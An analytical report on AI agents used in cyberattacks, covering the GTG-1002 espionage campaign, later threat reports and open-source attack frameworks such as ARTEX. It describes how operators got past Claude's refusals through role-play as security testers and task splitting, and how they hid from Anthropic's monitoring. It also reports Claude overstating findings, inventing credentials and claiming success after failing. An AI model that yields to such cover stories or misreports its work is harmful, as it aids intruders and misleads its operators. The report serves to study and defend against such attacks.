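Later evidence has made Anthropic's account more plausible. At the December hearing, the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates cited a new Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. AI models have since completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. These results are strong evidence that agents can chain the stages of an attack together. But they come from different agents and mostly newer models, so they don't confirm how much of the campaign GTG-1002's agents carried out.

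### What got past Claude's refusals

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but according to the company, the operators got around the training in two ways. They posed as staff of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and they split the work into smaller tasks so that the requests did not reveal the malicious purpose.

The accounts differ on whether the cover story or splitting the attacks into parts mattered more. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that "the key was role-play", but also that the operators got Claude to carry out parts of the attacks "without access to the broader malicious context". The public post mentions the splitting first and the cover story second. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group used the cover story to deceive the model "in some instances", which may mean that other requests succeeded without it. But Graham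 also said that the deception came first, and that the hackers spread the work over many accounts once the models had agreed to help.

The two methods probably depended on each other. Testing a system for weaknesses is normal if the owner has given permission, but otherwise criminal. Anthropic says that each task looked legitimate alone, which must mean legitimate for somebody with permission, and the attackers' cover story implied that they had it. Splitting the work into separate tasks also helped keep the cover story believable, because an agent that saw attacks on 30 unrelated companies and government agencies would have had more reason to doubt that it was working for a security firm.

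The methods may also have worked on different agents. A sub-agent with one narrow task could comply because it lacked context. A lead agent that planned a whole attack would have known much more, so the cover story explains its compliance better than missing context does. This applies only if a Claude instance did the planning. If the hackers' own software held the plan, perhaps no instance of Claude ever had enough information to recognise the attack.

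Splitting a task into parts was enough on its own to prevent most refusals in DecompBench, but many of those parts were ordinary office work. A request to write an exploit is more suspicious, even in isolation, so GTG-1002 may have needed the cover story more than users in DecompBench did.

The case doesn't show how much splitting up the requests and using a cover story each contributed, because the hackers did both and nobody tested them separately. Measuring each effect would require trying the same requests whole and split, each with and without the cover story. Anthropic also doesn't say how many requests Claude refused. Its description of the campaign is consistent with a refusal rate of either 1% or 50%, since an operator can reword a refused request or try another account.

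The cover story should also have become less convincing as the attacks went on. A security tester may need to prove that data is accessible, but has little reason to sort a client's secrets by their value to an intelligence service, as Claude did for the hackers. Either the sub-agents had too little context to see the problem, or the models gave too much weight to a claim they had accepted earlier.

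At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that any request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Graham agreed that such requests are a key issue in cybersecurity. Because flagging them all would also hamper defenders, it is very useful for an attacker to pose as one.

### False results, human checks and detection

Claude's mistakes hindered the operators. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham added that it sometimes reported success after failing. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

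False results are especially troublesome in a multi-agent system because one agent's output becomes another's input. If a sub-agent reports access it doesn't have, the lead agent may plan the next stage around that access. An agent in DecompBench failed in a similar way after misreading a reply.

It is uncertain how long the operators spent on checks. Anthropic wrote of "careful validation", but in its examples the operator's part lasted between two and 20 minutes, which is hardly enough time for a person to verify hours of work. Perhaps the operators checked only the findings that mattered for the next decision, or did more checking outside Claude, where Anthropic could not see it. If they did more checking outside Claude, humans did a larger share of the work than the estimate suggests.

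Graham listed the need for human approval as another limitation, but it may have been the operator's choice. Guru and colleagues suggest that the operator kept control of the consequential decisions and delegated the rest, as a cautious manager might do with a human team. However capable their software is, spies have good reasons to decide for themselves when to break into a foreign ministry. Nobody let the agents try working without approval, so the case doesn't show that they would have failed.

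Because so few attacks succeeded, Ars Technica questioned whether the automation was useful and whether more traditional methods would have done better. There is no comparison group to test this. Anthropic's figure also covers only the intrusions it could confirm, and some attacks might have succeeded later if Anthropic had not interrupted the campaign. A few successes may be enough for a group that wants information from any of 30 valuable targets, particularly if each attempt takes little human time.

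Anthropic eventually detected the hackers because they kept the attack going for so long. It uses classifiers and pattern-matching rules to look for suspicious behaviour, and one of these systems raised an alert that led to a human investigation. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that this took two weeks because the group had hidden where its traffic came from, broken the attack into parts that looked harmless, and deceived the model. The hackers had also spread these parts over many accounts, which hid the attack from Anthropic's monitoring as well as from Claude. Anthropic improved its classifiers afterwards.

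These limits applied to the models of 2025, and some have probably weakened. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range without human help, so it must have noticed or avoided most of the errors that could have stopped it. Whether a developer can detect misuse depends less on the model's skill than on where the model runs. Anthropic could detect and ban GTG-1002 only because the group used its service rather than an open-weight model.

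### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers objected that Anthropic had published nothing they could check. Reports on hacking groups usually contain indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their networks. Anthropic's report had none, and it did not name the open-source tools the group used. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

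The British researcher Kevin Beaumont argued that the omission made the report useless to defenders, who could already detect the tools it described. Daniel Card, another researcher, dismissed the report as "marketing guff". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out, in comments quoted by CyberScoop, that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had intervened or how reliable the results were.

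The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic's report with a more open one that the security firm Volexity published a month earlier about another group. Volexity provided technical indicators and explained why it believed the group used language models, citing the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from the attacks, whereas Anthropic had direct records of it. Anthropic's evidence of AI use was therefore potentially stronger, but outsiders could not check the records.

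Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to release them publicly. Graham said at the hearing that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Private sharing answers the complaint that defenders received nothing, at least for organisations with those agreements. It doesn't help a small company that wants to search its own network, or a researcher who wants to test Anthropic's conclusions.

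In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published more details about the group's software and one of the intrusions, including the kinds of system the agents found and the records they collected. These details filled some of the gaps that critics had pointed out seven months earlier. They were consistent with the original report, but they were not an independent check on it because Klein was one of Guru's two co-authors.

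Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He told the US senator Chris Murphy that Murphy was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour their own companies. The Stack reported that Anthropic's security chief had backed away in 2024 from a claim that Claude Opus could find complex flaws, after another researcher showed that the model appeared to have invented the flaw in question.

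Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies. In testimony, Graham called for more government testing of models, better sharing of threat information, and limits on exporting advanced chips to China. LeCun's employer, which released open-weight models, also had commercial interests in the debate. Such interests are a reason to want outside confirmation, but they don't show that the account is false. The report was also awkward for Anthropic because it described how the company's product had helped spies break into major companies and government agencies.

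### The attribution to China

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the hackers used to hide their location, and their choice of targets, which matched known Chinese interests. The operators also kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and stopped for Chinese public holidays. Klein told CyberScoop that they worked from about nine to six and took weekends off. Klein also said that their infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and that some of the evidence had to remain secret.

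Working hours are weak evidence, because other countries share China's time zone and a careful group could imitate a Chinese schedule. The overlaps with earlier groups would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish them. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

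Some observers found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American service that was likely to notice them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, would have expected such a group to build something privately, and suggested that the hackers "did want to be seen" as a message to Washington. Graham's simpler explanation was that they used an American model because it was the best available. The hackers put effort into hiding their traffic, which fits Graham's explanation better.

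Later descriptions are slightly more guarded, with Anthropic's September 2026 report referring to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The attribution matters for judging who could repeat the attack, because a state can pay for skilled operators and a custom framework more easily than most criminals can. It has little bearing on how the agents worked or why Claude complied.

### How MITRE catalogued the case

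MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. Its entry on the campaign attributes the attacks to an espionage group with a "likely China nexus" and names task splitting and invented personas as ways around Claude's safeguards. The entry lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, each with a reference to Anthropic's report, so it classifies Anthropic's account and is not an independent source for it.

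In June 2026, Guru and colleagues observed that ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI system that links actions such as scanning a network or using stolen accounts into a whole attack and decides what to do next. ATT&CK does have identifiers for the individual actions, and one for obtaining access to an AI system. By the researchers' count, GTG-1002 used 30 techniques. Dozens of attackers that Anthropic rated as medium risk each used about as many, but Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. The researchers attributed the higher score to the way the group's agents connected the techniques. They also said that Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how to record such behaviour.

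## Phishing and exploit operations disclosed by AI companies in 2026

The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign left most of the hands-on work to agents and made the main decisions themselves. In 2026, AI companies disclosed more operations of this kind. Anthropic's September threat report gives the fullest accounts, covering misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, linked to Russian espionage, had automated much of its phishing. Another, whose members included two Chinese undergraduates, used teams of agents and searched continuously for software flaws.

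Anthropic is again the main source for these cases. It published indicators of compromise for some of them, which critics said its 2025 report lacked. Outsiders still can't use these indicators to check how much of the work the agents did.

### GTG-20006 and automated phishing

Anthropic calls the Russian-linked group GTG-20006 and says its evidence is consistent with public reports connecting the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The group mostly targeted government, military and diplomatic staff in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, as well as companies that make drones and drone parts.

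Besides a convincing email, a phishing campaign requires choosing recipients, registering web addresses, setting up servers, sending the messages and noticing when a recipient falls for one. GTG-20006 used AI for all of these steps, while the university trials of AI-written phishing covered only some of them.

Anthropic doesn't report how many emails the group sent or how many people fell for them, so the campaign's success rate can't be compared with the click rates in those trials. The group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military college, through phishing that abused the normal sign-in process of cloud email services. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and used stolen credentials to take more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

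Agents also did much of the work after a break-in. Under the operators' direction, they ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved through networks. They then extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

Other agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malicious software. If a product did, agents changed the software until the product no longer recognised it. Detection has traditionally slowed attackers because they had to rebuild a tool by hand once defenders learned to recognise it. Anthropic argues that automation could, "at least in theory", shift this burden back to defenders, but it gives no figures for how quickly or how often the rebuilding worked. The argument also applies mainly to defences that recognise known files. Blocking suspicious sign-ins, for example, doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's software.

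Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, including some that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which implies more success than the evidence shows. Anthropic's own count is also imprecise. Anthropic says elsewhere that the group scanned the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen organisations in the Ukrainian government alone.

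Anthropic places GTG-20006 mid-range in autonomy, among operations in which a human made each targeting decision and Claude carried it out. In the phishing work, the operators stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions the agents followed. Some tasks ran without human involvement, such as renewing stolen access and copying files from victims' cloud storage on a schedule.

GTG-20006 used several agents that acted on one another's results, but Anthropic doesn't describe a lead agent that divided a goal into tasks. The case is good evidence that a capable group can automate most of a phishing campaign, but weaker evidence that coordination between agents helps, because one agent running the same steps in turn might have done as well.

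Part of the account has outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method the group used to reach hotel guests through companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic cites Microsoft's work for the attack method, but not for AI's role in it.

### GTG-10007 and its teams of agents

Anthropic traced GTG-10007 to Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

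Press reports made the group look smaller than it may have been. CyberScoop and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) both say the two students ran the operation, whereas Anthropic says only that two of the operators were students. The case would be strong evidence that almost anyone can run such an operation if two students did it with a subscription, but it is weaker evidence if the group was larger and had training and industry experience.

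The public record is clearer here than for GTG-1002 about what divided the work. According to Anthropic, a lead AI agent divided reconnaissance and work inside breached networks among many sub-agents, which ran in parallel. The group also saved its target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions between sessions, so that agents could resume a campaign using information from earlier sessions.

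An agent that receives a list of targets and stolen passwords has plenty of warning signs. If the lead agent had those saved records, missing context can't explain why it complied, just as it couldn't for the GPT-4o lead agents that Hagag and colleagues tested. Anthropic doesn't say whether GTG-10007 used a cover story or how often Claude refused, so it remains unclear why Claude complied.

Some of the group's agents attempted intrusions while others scouted foreign government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. The operators also used Claude to develop malware, gather intelligence and look for unknown flaws in security products.

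The most ambitious part of GTG-10007's operation was its search for new flaws in the software of network and security devices. The 2024 experiments with teams of agents had used flaws that were already public. GTG-10007's agents examined the software, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploit code and tested it on copies in the group's own laboratory. They revised the code until it worked, and the successful exploits went into a private collection.

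One of these workflows produced more than a dozen "possible" new flaws in a month. Some may not be real, because Claude often overstated its findings in the 2025 campaign. In separate work on a major security product, the operators confirmed several previously unknown flaws in their own laboratory. The group also obtained working exploits for several families of devices. Laboratory tests are a good way to rule out false results, but the group ran these itself, and Anthropic doesn't say that the products' makers confirmed the flaws.

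It is also unclear how much the exploits achieved. Anthropic saw the group try to exploit the same kinds of device at several government organisations, but does not say that any attempt succeeded. The operators gained some of their access through weak or stolen passwords and exposed control panels, which does not require finding a new flaw.

GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations, and Anthropic describes successful thefts or intrusions at three. The group took students' personal data from an education technology company, reached a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic doesn't present the three as a complete list, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

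People built the workflows, read the output and took part in the intrusions. Anthropic says that they directed this hands-on work only at victims in China, although the automated reconnaissance was worldwide. That is a strange pattern for an espionage group, and Anthropic doesn't explain it. It also doesn't say how the group obtained the Southeast Asian records. Agents may have retrieved them without an operator being closely involved.

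The most automated part of the operation was probably the least harmful. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule and gathered material from websites and social media, including contract postings on US military and government sites. Other software summarised and scored the results. Much of this material was public, so the agents mainly saved the group reading time rather than uncovering secrets.

Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. The bans didn't remove the exploits the group had already collected.

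### GTG-50029, a single hacktivist

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software providers. The hacktivist used a team of sub-agents to examine systems before and after gaining access, review code, and check findings from different AI models. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, which let software use a model at the key owner's expense and made the activity look like the owner's.

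The hacktivist breached at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. The hacktivist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, using an exploit that Claude helped develop. The stolen data included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records from a campaign management service, some of which showed people's political opinions. The hacktivist put this material and data from older breaches into a search engine that let visitors look up people connected to a political movement by name.

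One person using sub-agents succeeded against a third of the targets, a much higher rate than GTG-10007's three known successes among 50. This doesn't show that the person was the better attacker, because small political organisations may be easier to break into than government networks, and Anthropic may have counted targets differently in the two cases.

### Autonomy, harm and cost

In all these operations, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack, how to profit from it and whether the results were good. Anthropic also warns against measuring harm by autonomy. Several of the most serious breaches in its report came from operations that a person directed at every step.

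Autonomy made some attacks faster. In one case, affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says that agents did nearly all of the work. In another intrusion, ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, too quickly for a security team that reviews alerts once a day to catch the attack in progress.

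The Next Web fairly summed up the hacking cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. Even the attackers who looked for new flaws used familiar kinds of exploit. In Anthropic's view, each victim now takes less labour, so attackers can pursue targets that were previously not worth the effort.

That is plausible, but the report doesn't measure it, because it has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, and says such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Of the three GTG cases above, the hacktivist's fits the claim best, because one person did work that would normally occupy several. GTG-20006 fits less well, since a group with ties to a state could probably have hired the people it needed.

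The attackers in these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, and points out that they have stronger safeguards. Limited access may be another reason. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before releasing it to the wider public.

### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

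Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it had found, which "aren't typical misuse". In a broader study that Anthropic published in June, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The company summarised each account's activity, and the researchers matched the techniques in the summaries to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, producing 13,873 observations.

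| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Of the 574 accounts whose users sought help with developing capabilities, 560 were used to seek malicious software. Most of these users were therefore using Claude to prepare for an attack. Far fewer used it to make decisions inside a network they had already entered, as GTG-1002 did. Even so, 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, an agent that attackers can use to write one program or to run an entire intrusion.

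In the second half of the year, requests related to developing capabilities fell by 12% and those related to phishing fell by 8.6%. Searches for user accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers were moving from preparation to live operations.

The researchers don't say whether the 8.6% fall in phishing is in percentage points or relative. A relative fall would be small, equivalent to going from 100 cases to about 91. The figure also describes the mix of activity in these accounts, not the number of phishing emails that people received. The study covers only bans under Anthropic's rules on hacking, so it may leave out fraudsters whom the company banned under other rules. The result is therefore compatible with Bengio and colleagues' judgement that AI very likely contributed to the recent rise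 in phishing.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's threat profile, which includes technical skill and intent, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. A traditional formula multiplies its components:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Multiplying the components gives zero if any one of them is zero, which makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. The researchers add them instead because they wanted to find cases that deserve attention even when part of the evidence is missing.

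As a simplified example, suppose each component runs from 0 to 10, and someone who clearly intends harm has used Claude to write working malware, but investigators know of no victim. The components might be 8 for the user, 7 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying them gives 0, while adding them gives 15 out of 30, or 50 on a scale of 100. A medium score can therefore describe an account that has not harmed anyone yet. The researchers say their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

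The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The researchers present this as evidence that attackers were using AI for riskier work without becoming more skilled themselves.

### Why skill was a poor guide to risk

Guru and colleagues found that technical skill, which security analysts usually treat as a sign of a dangerous attacker, was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. When they removed skill from the score and compared it with what remained, the correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used was an equally weak guide, with a correlation of 0.27. Whether people used the chatbot, the coding agent or Anthropic's service for software developers also made no clear difference.

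The researchers concluded that scaffolding, the software built around the model, will increasingly distinguish the most dangerous attackers. Their main example is GTG-1002, which received its top score because of how its agents linked techniques, not how many it used. When software runs the hacking tools, reads the results and decides what to do next, the operator needs less skill at each step and has time for more targets. A skilled person who asks a chatbot for one program at a time still has to do these steps by hand.

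The explanation is reasonable, and the teams and automated workflows in the September report are consistent with it. But the study did not measure scaffolding across the 832 accounts and compare it with skill. The claim rests mainly on GTG-1002 and is partly a forecast. GTG-1002 also fits poorly with the argument that skill matters less, because building its framework took skill.

Moving from one computer to another inside a network was the clearest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This fits the idea that dangerous users have the model act on live systems, where each step depends on the result of the last. But some of the difference arises because the researchers' score gives this kind of activity some of its highest weights. They took skill out of the score before testing it, but they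 don't report a similar correction for movement inside networks.

The selection of accounts for the study may also hide some of the effect of skill. If investigators documented in detail only accounts whose users were highly skilled or relied heavily on AI, the study would exclude unskilled people who used AI little, and skill and reliance on AI would look less connected than they are. The study also excludes skilled attackers whom Anthropic never caught.

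### Testing the rise from 33% to 56%

The rise in risk scores is too large to be due to chance. If about 416 accounts came from each half of the year, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would be roughly 16 to 29 percentage points. It is less certain that the accounts in the two halves are comparable.

Guru and colleagues included only accounts about which Anthropic knew enough to identify techniques. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in the share of accounts with medium or higher risk scores, from 33.5% to 56.1%. By a rough calculation, better detection could explain the whole rise, with no change in the mix of attackers, if it made these accounts about 2.5 times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk accounts, as they had been before.

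Anthropic improved its classifiers after the GTG-1002 campaign, during the second half of the study period. Better detection could explain much of the rise, but probably not all of it, because a 2.5-fold change would be large. The shift from preparation to live operations could mean that attackers changed their behaviour or that Anthropic became better at finding those already inside networks.

Newer models are another possible cause. The score partly measures how much the model contributed to the harm, which would tend to rise as Claude improved, even if the same people kept making the same requests. That would still be a real increase in danger, but it would be little evidence of who the attackers were or how many there were.

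The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although one group can hold many accounts, as GTG-1002 did. Anthropic employees selected the accounts, designed the score and applied it. The company shared some of the results with Verizon for its annual report on data breaches, but that isn't an independent scoring of the accounts. Having outsiders score a sample of the same accounts, without knowing which half of the year each came from, could be a much better test.

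### OpenAI's threat reports

OpenAI's 2026 threat reports contain little about hacking. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, covers scams, covert influence campaigns and one set of suspicious emails to US officials, but no break-ins or exploits.

The case closest to spear phishing involved accounts that probably originated in China. They used ChatGPT to draft emails offering paid consulting work to state officials and policy analysts. One user uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile so the model could personalise the message. OpenAI could not establish whether the users had sent the emails and found no evidence that anyone replied. It describes people prompting a chatbot, without any agents.

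A romance scam in the same report used more automation. The scammers, who very likely worked from Cambodia, advertised to Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted those who responded. Human workers, helped by ChatGPT, later took over and pressed them for larger and larger payments. The university trials of AI-written phishing did not test this kind of follow-up conversation. OpenAI thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT and could not verify their claims.

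OpenAI's later reports dealt mostly with propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns on social media, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers Russian and Iranian campaigns. OpenAI also acted against scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes its action against an attempt to copy the hidden reasoning of its models.

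Attackers do use OpenAI's models, however. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it had banned accounts linked to known Chinese hacking groups. These accounts had used ChatGPT to help with phishing and with writing scripts. Fadilpašić (2026) reports that an inexperienced hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in both Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to breach 14 companies. The difference between the two companies' reports may therefore reflect what each looks for and chooses to publish. Attackers may also have preferred Claude Code, but these reports can't show that, because both companies publish selected cases.

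When attackers combine models from several companies, each company sees only the activity on its own models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Ben Nimmo as saying that investigators then have "just a glimpse" of how people use a particular model. One model's refusal also may not stop an operation. In a case from the February report, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which OpenAI read as a sign that the campaign had gone ahead without its model.

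## Open-source attack frameworks in late 2026

The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had to build its own attack framework, which Anthropic's Jacob Klein called the hardest part of the system. By the autumn of 2026, attackers could download one. Developers had published several frameworks for security testing, and spies and criminals used them against governments, banks and operators of critical infrastructure. The person who runs such a framework chooses its model and can replace one that refuses a request.

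### How a testing tool became an attack tool

Software that automates penetration testers' work can also automate a real attack. ARTEX, the framework that has drawn the most attention, appeared on GitHub in July 2026 under the pseudonym Autumn-27. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an analysis by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes its general design. An operator enters a target and an objective, a lead agent breaks the objective into tasks, and sub-agents carry them out with security tools. The agents save their findings to a shared record, and the operator has relatively little to do once they start.

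ARTEX is much like the system that GTG-1002 built for itself in 2025. That group's operators had to pose as security testers to deceive Claude. Because ARTEX is a genuine testing tool, its requests may look like a tester's no matter who runs it.

According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), published on November 13, the developer intended ARTEX for authorised tests, but attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew the code from GitHub on October 8 after reports of abuse. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that the developer said in a statement that malicious users had abused the tool, and denied responsibility for their crimes.

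By then the code had been public for more than two months, and the withdrawal did little to limit its spread because copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available.

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), names four frameworks besides ARTEX that attackers have used: Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI.

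### Why 8,427 consoles are not 8,427 attackers

Operators control ARTEX through a web console, which anyone scanning the internet can find if it is publicly reachable. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 exposed consoles in data collected between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code, or about 160 a day, compared with roughly ten a day between the July release and October 8.

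Publicity may explain much of this jump. Microsoft and other companies published reports on ARTEX attacks in October and November, and these reports would have interested researchers as well as criminals. The Hacker News notes that researchers and professional testers also run consoles.

The total is also cumulative, so a console that was online for one afternoon in August may count the same as one used every day. One operator can run several consoles. The FBI cites a much lower figure, just over 1,600 in early November, perhaps because it covers only consoles online at the time. Both figures leave out consoles behind firewalls or on private networks, where a careful attacker has good reason to hide them.

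The counts are therefore good evidence that many people can get and run ARTEX, but very weak evidence of how many use it to attack anyone. The same is true of the more than 700 copies of PentAGI that Cisco Talos found on the internet.

### Storm-0940 and the 2,250 cloud tenants

In *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (October 21, 2026), Microsoft attributed an attack on ConnectWise, which makes IT management software, to a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. In a supply chain attack, the attacker compromises a supplier to reach its customers. Storm-0940 took over the identities that ConnectWise's applications used to sign in to customers' cloud systems.

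Storm-0940's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud tenants, which are organisations' separate areas within a shared cloud service. They made 2,900 attempts per minute, according to Kapko (2026) in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. Most of the group's targeting failed. But Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that Microsoft found the group had gained lasting, privileged access to the cloud systems of "many organizations". Microsoft did not give a number.

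The FBI's November notice blurred the distinction between attempted sign-ins and actual access by stating that the ConnectWise attack had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants. The copy published six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) has "attempted sign-ins" instead. The FBI probably corrected its wording, and the later version matches Microsoft's account.

The time taken for a whole intrusion is better evidence of what the agents contributed than the rate of sign-in attempts. The rate is poor evidence because ordinary password-guessing software can also work very quickly. In several cases, Storm-0940 gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation, and gaining that access requires a series of different steps and decisions. But these are the fastest cases, and Microsoft's figures don't show how long a typical intrusion took.

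### Other campaigns with ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI

The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign by Vapor Panda, a group based in China. According to The Hacker News, the attackers targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malicious software at nine. That is a success rate of at most 4.5% by this measure, although they may have entered other networks without planting anything. A low rate can still be worthwhile if each attempt takes little time or money. At 4.5%, a group with time for only 20 targets would expect about one success.

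Criminals also used ARTEX. The FBI describes profit-motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which the attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

CyberStrikeAI, another open-source testing tool, divides an attack among 44 agents. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company TrendAI found a server on which someone had used it in October 2026. The framework had checked at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, for exploitable weaknesses and had written a report on each in the same format. It could also produce fake login pages in Japanese, so it covered part of a phishing campaign. The published account doesn't give the number of successful break-ins.

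Nobody compared the 44 agents with a single agent, so their number is little evidence of how well the system worked. In David and Gervais's experiment, a team of specialist agents did worse than one agent. TrendAI's evidence is better for judging how fully the system was automated, because the server held logs, target lists and results that an outside observer would not normally see.

TrendAI studied the servers of two other attackers at the same time and found that AI had a smaller role in both cases. In one, a person led a 24-day campaign, with a model helping with planning and tool writing, and stole land records, credentials and email data. In the other, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts. The clearest theft in the three cases therefore came from a person-led campaign, which fits Anthropic's warning, based on its own cases, against judging harm by how autonomously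 the AI acted.

### Google's findings and the first "fully automated" attack

Google's security researchers found that attackers could also quickly assemble a team of agents themselves. In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and prepared instructions for agents, according to CyberInsider. The attacker built the system and launched a large credential theft operation in less than six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the operation compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

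Building the system and carrying out the attack took six hours in total, much less than GTG-1002's long preparation. But the two attack systems may have differed greatly in complexity. Collecting credentials from many exposed systems involves repeating similar steps, while GTG-1002's agents spied inside individual networks over several sessions. There may also be far fewer victims than the thousands of credentials suggest, since one organisation can lose many at once.

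In February, Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully automated AI cyberattack. In November, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first one, using a system it calls exploit_agent. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces even when they succeed.

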